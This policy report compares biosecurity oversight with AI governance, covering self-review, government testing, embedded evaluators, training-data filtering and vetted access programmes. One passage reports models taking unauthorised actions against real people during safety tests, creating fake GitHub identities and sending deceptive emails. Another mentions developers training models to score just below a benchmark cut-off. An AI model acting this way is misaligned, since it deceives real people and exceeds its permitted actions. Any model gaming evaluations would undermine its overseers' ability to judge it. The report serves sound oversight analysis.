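| Embedded evaluators | Staff of outside research groups | Their employers, by agreement with the company | No | Internal information within an agreed scope | Their own reports, after redaction |
| Executive Order 14409 review | Officials from several agencies | The US government | Not formally | Nearly finished models, for up to 30 days | Nothing so far |

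### Companies reviewing themselves

OpenAI's safety advisory group, which reviewed the altered versions of gpt-oss, is internal and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that a committee of its board would oversee safety and could delay a release. Under Anthropic's 2024 scaling policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided whether a model had adequate safeguards, and had to report their decision to the board and to a trust that elects some of the directors.

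These groups are the closest equivalent to a university's review committee, and they see more than any outsider. They can order another test, examine a partly trained model or ask the engineers what went wrong. They can also act immediately, as OpenAI did when it postponed gpt-oss.

AI companies have a conflict of interest when they review their own models. University biologists may not review projects in which they have a stake. Most senior employees of an AI company own shares or options in it, so under that rule hardly any of them could review their employer's next model. A funder can also overrule a university committee's lenient decision by refusing the grant. A private AI developer has no such funder, though its own directors may overrule it.

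### Government testers

In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer. Under these agreements, the government's scientists could tell a company about a problem they found, but they could not delay the release or count on being able to tell the public.

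The UK AI Security Institute also depends on developers' cooperation and has no legal power to block a model. It is more willing to publish its findings, even when they are awkward. In August 2026 it disclosed that two models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests in July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The models created fake identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails to maintainers of real software. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off important safeguards. It responded by building network controls and live monitoring.

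This was the AI equivalent of a laboratory accident, and the reviewers caused it. Testing what a model can do without safeguards requires running it without them. Each extra reviewer that tests dangerous models this way can improve safety, but also adds another place where a test can go wrong.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Two developers gave outside evaluators much closer access in autumn 2026. One was Anthropic, which announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto the METR staff's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

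OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

A short redaction can still remove the most important evidence. In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, so readers could not check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion. METR still published a conclusion that Anthropic might have preferred to word itself, and it separately criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating the speed-up.

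The comparison with bank examiners somewhat overstates the evaluators' power. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can fine the bank or order it to change, and the bank cannot ask the examiner to leave. The evaluators have similar access but no such authority behind them. Their position is more like the NSABB's, except that they can see the work while it is under way.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

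On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which brought US security agencies into the review of new models. It works roughly as follows:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, develops a classified benchmark with other agencies. The benchmark measures how well a model can attack or defend computer systems.
2. The NSA's director uses the results to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
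3. A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer then releases the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, or to the public.

The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so officials who find something alarming on day 29 cannot use the order to stop the release. They have other means, such as the export controls the government used in June to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That precedent gives companies good reason to volunteer.

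The agencies had until 1 August to work out the details. On 4 August the White House showed a framework to a group of companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that day that the text might not be final. Two days later, Nolan wrote that those companies had agreed to it. The White House had still not published the framework in mid-October, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*.

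Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. They say it covers models that are closed-source, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security, but does not clearly define the last two conditions. Companies are supposed to submit a model when it is almost ready to launch. Officials from several agencies run the review, and the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs. The developer's staff would have only limited access to it during the review.

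Testing an almost finished model lets reviewers assess the product people will use, but it leaves little time to change anything. Thirty days is enough for automated tests and expert probing. The limit on staff access is more promising because it would give some protection against theft and misuse before release, risks that most release reviews don't cover.

The framework appears to have two gaps that experience in biology makes easy to see. The first is that its benchmark measures cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen might not qualify if it were mediocre at hacking. The strongest general-purpose models tend to be good at both, so this gap is smaller for them than for specialised biological models.

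The gap for open-weight models is larger. If the reports are right, the government reviews only hosted models and leaves out open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. One practical reason is that the Chinese companies behind many of the leading open-weight models were never likely to hand them to the NSA. But the policy also leaves out American developers, who might have agreed. Nolan reports that some of them are unsure whether they could submit a model, and that some fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

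The order also moves the work away from civilian scientists. The Commerce Department's standards institute, which houses CAISI, helps with a framework for companies to disclose their models, but the Congressional Research Service does not list it among the agencies responsible for the benchmark. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to lead so that the public can see and question its decisions. The NSA has a strong claim to the cyber benchmark because few civilian offices know as much about breaking into computers, but it has no similar claim to judge biological capabilities.

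### Secret tests and secret rules

Secrecy is easiest to justify for the benchmark's contents. A developer that knew the questions could train its model on them, deliberately or by accident, which would make the scores much less meaningful. It might also train the model to score just below the cut-off. A good cyber benchmark could include unpatched software flaws or methods that the NSA itself uses, and publishing those would directly help attackers.

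Companies also hand over unreleased products more readily if their competitors cannot learn about them. Officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention made a similar point to GAO about biology, where proposals may contain proprietary or private information. But the Congressional Research Service warns that a government store of sensitive model details and information on cyber threats would be an attractive target for hackers.

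None of this explains why the government should hide the rules as well as the test. A developer that was not in the room on 4 August cannot prepare for a definition it has never read. Critics on both sides of the regulation debate object to this secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter federal rules, argued that a rulebook known only to the companies cannot protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries about overregulation, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Conner adds that outsiders cannot tell whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect the UK AI Security Institute's access.

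P3CO provides some evidence of what happens when a government keeps such a review mostly private. The health department published its eight criteria, which is more than the White House has done for AI, but not the reviewers' names or their full reasons. The department did not announce that the reviewers had cleared the two bird flu projects in 2018. The public found out from *Science* in February 2019, and Lipsitch and Inglesby protested in the *Washington Post* that the government was making such decisions in private. Years later, an auditor and a magazine still gave contradictory accounts of whether the reviewers had changed anything.

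Much of the secrecy had little to do with security. Health agencies already reported the outcomes of their dual-use reviews, and the measures they took to reduce risk, to the White House. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration told GAO that they did not publish such information because nobody required them to. Other health officials favoured publishing general information, such as how many projects the agencies had reviewed and how many they had turned down because of the risks. GAO expects more openness to increase public trust, which is plausible, but it did not measure the effect.

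Whether to publish reviewers' names is a harder question. Outsiders need the names to check for conflicts of interest, but virologists have received threats over gain-of-function research, and named reviewers might too. If a government judged the names too dangerous to release, it could instead publish the rules on conflicts of interest and the reviewers' fields of expertise.

Totals are much easier to publish. Every year, the Federal Select Agent Program reports how many restricted experiments it reviewed and how many it approved or denied. The NSA could likewise publish how many models it tested, how many it designated and how many of them developers later changed, without revealing any benchmark questions. People could treat P3CO's four referrals as evidence of a weak system only because the health department had published enough information to count them.

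## Withholding part of the information or part of the capability

An editor can print a dangerous paper's conclusions and leave out its methods, and an AI developer can release a model without one kind of capability. Partial release is attractive because much of the value of a paper or model often lies outside its dangerous part. It works only if the dangerous part can be separated from the rest, is hard for outsiders to rebuild, and remains available to people with a good reason to have it.

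### No channel for the H5N1 details

When the NSABB advised the journals in 2011 to cut the methods from the two H5N1 papers, the US government said it was working on a mechanism to give people with a legitimate need secure access to the details, in a statement the National Academies later reprinted. *Nature* and *Science* agreed in principle to redact the papers on the condition that this access be provided, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*.

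The journals could have cut the text quickly, but creating a channel for sharing the full version was much harder, because someone had to choose recipients in dozens of countries and stop them from passing the details on. John Steinbruner, a security scholar at the University of Maryland, asked in *A system for redacted papers* who would decide which people got the full version. Participants at the WHO's February 2012 meeting rejected redaction partly because national and international law was too complex to allow a quick solution, but they accepted that such a channel might be needed later (The Poultry Site, *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting*, 2012).

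A 1985 presidential directive lets the US government classify fundamental research or leave it open, with "nothing in between", in the words of *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*. Classifying the bird flu work was impractical because the researchers had done it in unclassified laboratories.

In March 2012, all the voting members of the NSABB agreed on the "critical need" for a way to share sensitive findings selectively. The board expected other results "in the very near future" that should reach some researchers and health officials but not the general public.

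### A new botulinum toxin that old antitoxin could stop

The next prominent case came in 2013, when Stephen Arnon's team at California's public health department reported a new type of botulinum toxin, the first in more than 40 years, from a baby with botulism. Botulinum toxins are the most poisonous substances known, and doctors treat botulism with antitoxins that each work against particular types. According to *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, the existing antitoxins had failed to neutralise the new type in the standard test on mice.

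The team published its findings but withheld the toxin's gene sequence until someone had developed an effective antitoxin. The journal waived its rule that authors must deposit sequences in a public database. Two experts interviewed for CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* knew of no earlier case in which life scientists had voluntarily withheld findings for security reasons.

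The restriction was sensible given the evidence the team had. It covered one clearly defined item, left the medical findings openly available and specified what would end it.

But existing antitoxin already worked against the toxin. When CDC scientists finally examined the strain, they found that its toxin was a natural hybrid of two known types. The CDC's Robert Tauxe explained in GBH's *Worries about unusual botulinum toxin prove unfounded* (2014) that the part the immune system recognises closely resembled one of them. A later study by the CDC and the University of Wisconsin, covered in CIDRAP's *Study: Novel botulinum toxin less dangerous than thought*, confirmed that the antitoxin was effective. Still, the original team's concern had some basis. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins* reports that antitoxins neutralised the hybrid 20 to more than 500 times less efficiently than they neutralised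 the reference toxins.

The overestimate lasted so long because hardly anyone could check it. The CDC asked for the strain in 2011 but did not receive it until January 2014, according to NPR's *Who's protecting whom from deadly toxin* (2014). Within a year of receiving it, the CDC knew that the existing antitoxin worked. If it had received the strain when it asked, it could have known this before the 2013 paper came out. An Army scientist told NPR that earlier access would have given researchers "a jump on things".

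Most arguments for sharing restricted material concern the people who would use it, such as doctors and vaccine designers. The botulinum case suggests a reason to share it with independent testers too, because they may be the only people who can show that a restriction is unnecessary. The outside evaluators who could not get Fable 5's own answers in biology were in a similar position.

### DNA screening and tiered access

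By 2025, researchers at Microsoft had the kind of channel that the NSABB had wanted in 2012. They were studying how companies that make DNA to order screen for sequences that could produce dangerous proteins. Protein design software can rewrite such a sequence so that it looks unfamiliar but might still code for a protein that works in much the same way. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, found that the screening programs could not reliably detect these redesigned sequences. The team worked with four DNA companies on patches that greatly improved detection, and published in *Science* after the patches were in use.

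Every DNA supplier can learn from the paper that the gap existed and that a patch helps. The detailed data and code are more sensitive because they could show which designs had passed the screening. Microsoft therefore placed them with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that the material is sorted into tiers by hazard, starting with low-risk summaries. Applicants state their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to grant access. Approved users sign agreements that include non-disclosure terms. The arrangement also allows for declassifying material and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

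This answers Steinbruner's question by naming who decides, and it avoids the botulinum team's mistake of leaving decisions about access to the scientists who made the discovery. It was also an easier case than H5N1, because the researchers had time to set up the system before publication and the people who most needed the details worked in a small industry that had helped with the study.

The protection is weaker against a skilled designer. Wittmann and colleagues used open-source software, so someone with enough expertise could repeat much of the work without applying to IBBIS. Withholding the files makes this slower and more expensive, which is still useful while DNA companies install the patches.

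### Removing hazardous text before training

A developer cannot redact a finished model in the same way, because no identifiable passage in its weights contains a particular fact about viruses. Training the model to refuse dangerous questions is easier, but if the weights are open, users can remove the refusals with little effort. The developer can instead leave the hazardous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it.

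*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment behind the tenfold improvement that the 2026 Singapore Consensus describes. The researchers, mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (fragments of text) and varied which documents they left out. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

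The filter worked in two steps. A program first searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which another AI model had compiled from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. More than 90 per cent of the training documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged. A small classifier could then examine the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main training stage. In a milder version, they used the classifier only in the final stage of training, where it reduced the share removed from about 9 to 5 per cent. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

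To avoid handling real weapons information, the researchers tested the models on related but harmless knowledge. One sample question concerns the mutations seen when H5N1 became able to spread through the air between mammals, which have been public since journals published the two papers in 2012. The researchers also had to repair the test, because always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original multiple-choice version, where random guessing would score 25. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version in which a model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives.

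On that harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They stayed far behind the unfiltered model even after 10,000 steps of further training on some 300 million tokens of related scientific text. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. They also added false biology to the training data to make the models more resistant, but this brought no convincing benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazard test.

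The experiment shows that filtering can remove specialised knowledge from a small model. It is weaker evidence about a frontier model, which can work out facts that a small one has to memorise. O'Brien and colleagues describe 10,000 steps as a modest amount of training in absolute terms. People can sometimes restore an ability that a developer has removed.

The experiment also doesn't show how much honest users would lose. The researchers used school and college questions to check that the models kept their knowledge of ordinary biology, but left out virology and medical genetics because these overlapped too much with the hazard test. A virologist might therefore find a filtered model almost useless, even though a historian or a programmer would probably notice no difference.

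### The viruses missing from Evo 2

Evo 2 is an AI model trained on DNA sequences. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and its partners released its weights in February 2025. They trained it on genomes from across the living world but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. In their tests, the model performed poorly on these viruses, as they had intended.

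Separating the hazardous part was easier here than in *Deep Ignorance*. A web page about vaccines may mix harmless and hazardous facts, but a viral genome is a separate record, and databases usually list the virus's host. The developers could also keep bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, which doctors hope to use against antibiotic-resistant infections.

But a virus's host is a crude guide to its danger. The exclusion covers smallpox and Ebola, but also the adeno-associated viruses that gene therapists need. Researchers who track crop diseases or design vaccines lose the model's help with the viruses they study. The rule resembles Anthropic's subject boundary for Fable 5, but Anthropic could narrow its boundary in August by retraining a classifier, while Evo 2's developers would have to train the model further and publish it again to narrow theirs.

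The exclusion also binds nobody else. The same genomes are in public databases, and another developer can include them in its own model.

### Grading biological data by risk

Some biosecurity specialists therefore want to control the most dangerous data before any developer trains on it. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends secure platforms for high-risk datasets, with tiered access and a record of who has used which data. It also recommends that publishers, funders and security agencies agree on when to redact methodological details or delay their publication.

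In February 2026, a group that included Jaspreet Pannu and Doni Bloomfield proposed a more specific scheme in *Science*, with five "biosecurity data levels" loosely modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. Most biological data would be at the lowest level, with no restrictions. The strictest controls would apply to a small amount of data that could teach a model how changes to a virus affect dangerous traits, such as how easily it spreads.

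Grading data would give every developer the same starting point. It would also let a vaccine designer apply for a restricted dataset, an option that a filtered open model doesn't offer. But grading can do little about information that is already public, such as the 1918 influenza genome, so the proposals matter most for experiments not yet published.

Graders would also have to predict which data will prove dangerous, the same kind of problem that troubled the drafters of the 2012 list of agents. Prediction may be harder with AI, because a dataset that reveals little to a human reader may become informative when a model combines it with thousands of others. Restricting anything that might be useful to a future model would slow a great deal of ordinary biology.

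### Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing hacking from a model that writes code

The clearest recent figures on removing an ability from a large model come from cybersecurity. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of its 2.8-trillion-parameter open-weight model Kimi K3. During development, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in later trial-and-error training. The company removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

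Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. Its test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. A model passed a task if it managed to take control of the program within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
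| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Moonshot said it would publish the weights by 4 November, which would let anyone download a model that solves about four in five of these tasks.

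*Deep Ignorance* offers a likely explanation for the small effect. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents, such as facts about particular viruses. Exploiting a software flaw depends much more on understanding how programs work, which a model also learns from ordinary code. Moonshot could not have removed that understanding without ruining the model for programmers.

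The company also wanted only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), which is a narrower aim than making the model harmless. By that standard, the removal made a real difference, because K3.1 Pro scored 4.7 points below DeepSeek's model instead of 4.8 points above it. An attacker who could already download DeepSeek's model gained little from Moonshot's, at least on this test.

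Moonshot also pointed out that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. That comparison is less reassuring, because the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and block accounts. In an open model, refusals are a poor substitute for those controls. NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, reported that when British and American government testers examined the earlier Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. On a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. K3's limited ability therefore protected against misuse better than its safeguards did, and K3.1 Pro is much more capable.

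Few developers publish a comparison like Moonshot's. O'Brien and colleagues noted in August 2025 that several leading companies had mentioned filtering their training data, but that none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. Without the 90.5 per cent figure, outsiders would know only that Moonshot had removed some hacking data, and might assume that this had removed most of the model's hacking ability.

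### What removal means for open weights

For a hosted model, removing an ability adds a safeguard to classifiers and account checks. For an open-weight model, removal is one of the few safeguards that can survive publication. On current evidence, developers can remove specialised biological knowledge fairly well but hacking skill only slightly. They should therefore not treat removal as a reason to publish a model that is far more capable at hacking than anything already available.

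A developer that removes too much, as the botulinum team did in withholding its sequence, can publish a fuller version later, but it cannot take back weights it has already released. This favours removing doubtful material before an open release, provided that somebody later checks whether the restriction was necessary.

Honest users lose out in the meantime, some more than others. Most programmers have probably lost little with K3.1 Pro, which scored 65.7 per cent on a test of coding agents, close to the 66.4 per cent of Claude Opus 5.5, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. A coding score for the version without the removal would settle how much they lost. Security staff lose more, because they sometimes have to exploit a flaw to prove that it is serious. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations check old software that nobody else examines. Those organisations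 may be unable to afford the best hosted models, or be in countries where those models are not sold.

A developer can reduce this drawback by publishing the filtered model and hosting a fuller one for vetted users. Moonshot tested a version without the removal, so it already has one, but it would have to guard those weights against theft. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a cheaper option for hosted models: the developer keeps the sensitive knowledge in a separate database and connects the model to it only for trusted users. A virologist could then get the missing material without the developer training a second model.

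## Checking users instead of capabilities

A developer that keeps a fuller model for trusted users has to decide whom to trust. Anyone who controls the supply of a dangerous item can require people to identify themselves before supplying it. Biology has two systems of this kind, one for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and one for customers who order DNA. AI companies have since built similar programmes for their strongest models. Honest applicants bear most of the burden, in delay, paperwork and lost privacy.

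### Registering laboratories and the people in them

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to white supremacists, used a false letterhead to buy three vials of plague bacteria by mail. Owning them broke no federal law, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. Congress began regulating transfers of dangerous pathogens the next year, and after the anthrax attacks of 2001 it extended the rules to possession and use.

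The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run the resulting system, the Federal Select Agent Program. It works in five steps:

1. A laboratory that wants to hold a listed pathogen or toxin registers with one of the two agencies. It describes the agents, the rooms and the planned work, and names an official who is responsible for compliance.
2. Everyone who will have access sends fingerprints and personal details to the FBI. The FBI looks for legal bars such as a serious criminal conviction, unlawful drug use or involvement in terrorism. An approval lasts three years at most.
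3. For the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1, the laboratory must also assess each person's suitability before granting access, and must keep watching for warning signs.
4. Government inspectors visit the laboratory, sometimes unannounced.
5. The laboratory keeps inventories and access records, obtains approval before each transfer, and reports any theft, loss or release.

Somewhat more than 200 organisations are registered, few enough for inspectors to know them all. Holding a listed agent without registering is a crime. The system also caused some of the decline in research output per dollar that Dias and colleagues measured.

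The FBI's check searches only for trouble already on record, so it can exclude a convicted felon but not a respected scientist who has never been in trouble.

### Screening the people who order DNA

A company that makes DNA to order can check both the sequence and the buyer. Software compares the order with the genes of regulated pathogens and toxins. Staff confirm the buyer's name, institution and address, and look for the buyer on government lists of barred parties. If the sequence matches something dangerous, they ask what the buyer wants it for and whether the institution has a legitimate use for it. They can then fill the order, refuse it or alert the FBI.

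Many of the largest gene synthesis suppliers screen by choice, under a common protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group formed in 2009. The US government has issued voluntary guidance since 2010. In 2024 the White House issued a framework under which recipients of federal life-science money would buy only from suppliers that screen. President Trump's May 2025 order on gain-of-function research gave officials 90 days to revise or replace that framework, but the deadline passed in August with no replacement. At the start of 2026, no federal law required suppliers to screen. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar then introduced a bill that would require it. The European Commission had proposed similar duties for the EU in December 2025.

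The voluntary system has large gaps. In a test reported in 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, with the FBI's approval. They disguised the orders by simple methods and placed them for an organisation that does no laboratory work. Thirty-six suppliers sent the DNA. An order from an organisation with no laboratory should prompt questions, even if a supplier could fairly answer that this buyer was harmless.

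Better screening would not have stopped every order that worried people. David Evans was a professor at a well-known university and had a medical purpose when he bought the DNA for his horsepox virus, and most customer checks would approve such a buyer.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI's investigation centred for years on Steven Hatfill, a scientist whom the government later exonerated and paid a settlement worth $5.8 million. In 2010 the Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins had acted alone, and closed the case. Ivins had worked on anthrax vaccines for decades at the Army's infectious-disease institute in Maryland. He held a security clearance and had helped the FBI analyse the letters. He died by suicide in July 2008,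 before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence.

Much of the case depended on genetic evidence. The spores in the letters included a few variants with unusual mutations, and the FBI developed tests for four of them. It found all four in only eight of more than 1,000 samples collected from laboratories, and traced those eight to a flask in Ivins's care.

The National Research Council reviewed this work in 2011 and found the link weaker than the Justice Department had suggested. Its committee agreed that the letters contained the Ames strain and that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask being the source. But the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, a possibility investigators had not rigorously explored. The committee concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. It did not judge whether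 Ivins was guilty, and the FBI also relied on other evidence, such as his unusual late hours in the laboratory.

There is more doubt about who sent the anthrax letters than about what kind of person did. Only about 20 laboratories were known to hold the Ames strain, so the sender had probably obtained it through one of them.

If the FBI was right, the attacker had the credentials and the medical purpose that a vetting programme looks for. A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists later examined Ivins's records and reported that his psychiatric history should have disqualified him from a clearance, and that officials could have found the information if they had followed it up. But the panel had the benefit of hindsight and started from the FBI's conclusion. In 2009 the NSABB found too little evidence that formal reliability programmes reduce the threat from insiders to justify imposing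 one nationwide. Even so, the suitability assessments for Tier 1 agents came in three years later.

Vetting lowers the share of users who intend harm, but the people who pass are more skilled than the public and work with fewer safeguards. One bad actor among them can therefore do more damage than one among ordinary users, so monitoring after approval matters as much as the initial check. Monitoring the use of a hosted model is easier than monitoring a flask of pathogens that many people could open.

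### What AI companies check, and what they unlock

AI companies started by granting exceptions manually. In 2025 Anthropic gave some users access to models without its usual classifiers after reviewing their organisation's legitimacy, compliance record and information security. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* was open only to select institutions that already had service agreements with the company.

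The first large programme was in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, for defensive work. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system. Anthropic chose the members instead of setting criteria that anyone could try to meet. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* explained that safeguards strong enough for a general release did not yet exist.

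By autumn both Anthropic and OpenAI had programmes with application forms. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the most detailed rules. For biology, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers its mainline models, while its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* covers a separate family built for biologists. Anthropic developed its equivalent, the Life Sciences Verification Program, with the US government.

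| Programme | Who may apply | What the company checks | What it unlocks | What stays blocked | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Cyber Verification | Organisations; individuals for the lowest tier only | Identity, type of work, declared security controls; proof of expertise for higher tiers | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with fewer cyber blocks | Extortion, mass destruction of data and other banned uses; research biology | Data retention and misuse monitoring by default; Anthropic can narrow or end access |
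| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification | Life-science professionals; at first, US organisations only | Vetting in partnership with the US government | Mythos, with safeguards suited to professional research | Everything that its other safeguards cover | 30-day data retention by default |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology | Organisations | Identity, authority to apply, a purpose that fits the institution's mission | Mainline models for approved biology work | Uses outside the approved application; GPT-Rosalind | The customer reports misuse within 24 hours; OpenAI can suspend access |
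| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Organisations; laboratories at US universities | Government ID, research purpose, governance, access controls | Biology models in two tiers, Discovery and Research | Customer-facing products; Research models for Discovery users | Each tier has its own safeguards, with stricter monitoring on Discovery |

The cyber programme has three tiers, and applicants must provide more evidence for more dangerous work. Defense Access covers tasks such as analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real. Applicants must prove who they are, describe their work and meet basic account-security rules. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

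Red Team Access also permits writing exploits and carrying out authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 people. A testing firm can qualify by showing a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. Without either, it needs a year-old business registration, two certified testers, public information about its services, and a recent reference or redacted report.

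The highest tier, Specialized Access, is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. It allows up to 25 users per organization, and Anthropic reviews each applicant in depth with the US government. Glasswing's members moved into this tier in October without a new review for current models. Glasswing had more than 200 members by June, so at 25 users each, more than 5,000 people could have had the least restricted access.

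Approval in one field does not carry over to another. A power company's security team with the highest tier of cyber access is still subject to Anthropic's ordinary biology safeguards. An approved firm also cannot simply resell its access. A security firm needs separate approval to use the model on a client's behalf, and for most such services the client may see only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed.

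OpenAI divides its biology users by the work they do. Rosalind Discovery is for everyday tasks such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. Rosalind Research is for frontier work and includes the newer GPT-6 model, which the company offers to a limited set of approved organisations.

### Does an institution vouch for everyone in it?

The Select Agent Program requires the FBI to check each person who will handle a select agent. AI companies mostly check the organisation and the person applying on its behalf, then rely on the organisation to choose the other users.

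The gap is widest at the lowest cyber tier. On Anthropic's Team plan, approval switches on Defense Access for every user in the organisation, and the administrator cannot limit it to the security staff. At the higher tiers, an organisation can add only members of the team it named in the application, and it must declare that it runs background checks. But a declaration is weaker than a check by the developer or the FBI, because an employer may not ask the questions the FBI would, and a small firm may have only an informal idea of what a background check involves.

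OpenAI also puts much of this duty on the customer. An organisation in the Trusted Access programme declares whether it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insider risk and a named person who oversees access. For GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's *Request access* adds that organisations should admit only people with a defined need and remove them promptly when that need ends. Approval of one laboratory does not extend to the rest of the campus, so a university email address is not enough. A principal investigator applies for the laboratory, so at least someone who knows the users chooses them.

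*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes that research institutions vouch for their own scientists who use biological AI tools. It argues that checking content works poorly for these tools because nobody can reliably predict what a new sequence will do. The proposal borrows from anti-money-laundering rules, which require banks to identify their customers and watch for suspicious behaviour.

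The argument about content is good, and the redesigned sequences that passed DNA screening support it. But the comparison with banks makes the proposal look stronger than it is. A bank that neglects its checks can face a large fine from a regulator, while a university that vouches carelessly for a scientist would mainly risk losing its access, although OpenAI also makes customers cover third-party claims that arise from improper use. Vouching also might not have excluded Ivins, since his employer would presumably have vouched for him.

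Monitoring is supposed to catch what the institution misses, yet the companies relax some of it for users they trust more. OpenAI monitors the Discovery tier more strictly than the Research tier, which has the more capable models. Anthropic normally retains data from approved cyber users to look for misuse, but it exempts some organisations from retention. It is also introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which runs automated checks on data that the customer stores. By default, the customer's own staff do any human review. This arrangement protects trade secrets and patients' records, but it protects less well against misuse by someone on the team that reviews the alerts.

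Outsiders can also take over an approved account. Anthropic therefore makes cyber customers replace their access keys every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 even customers in the lowest tier must use login methods that resist phishing. These rules protect against a stolen password but not against misuse by an employee who logs in normally.

### Who is left out

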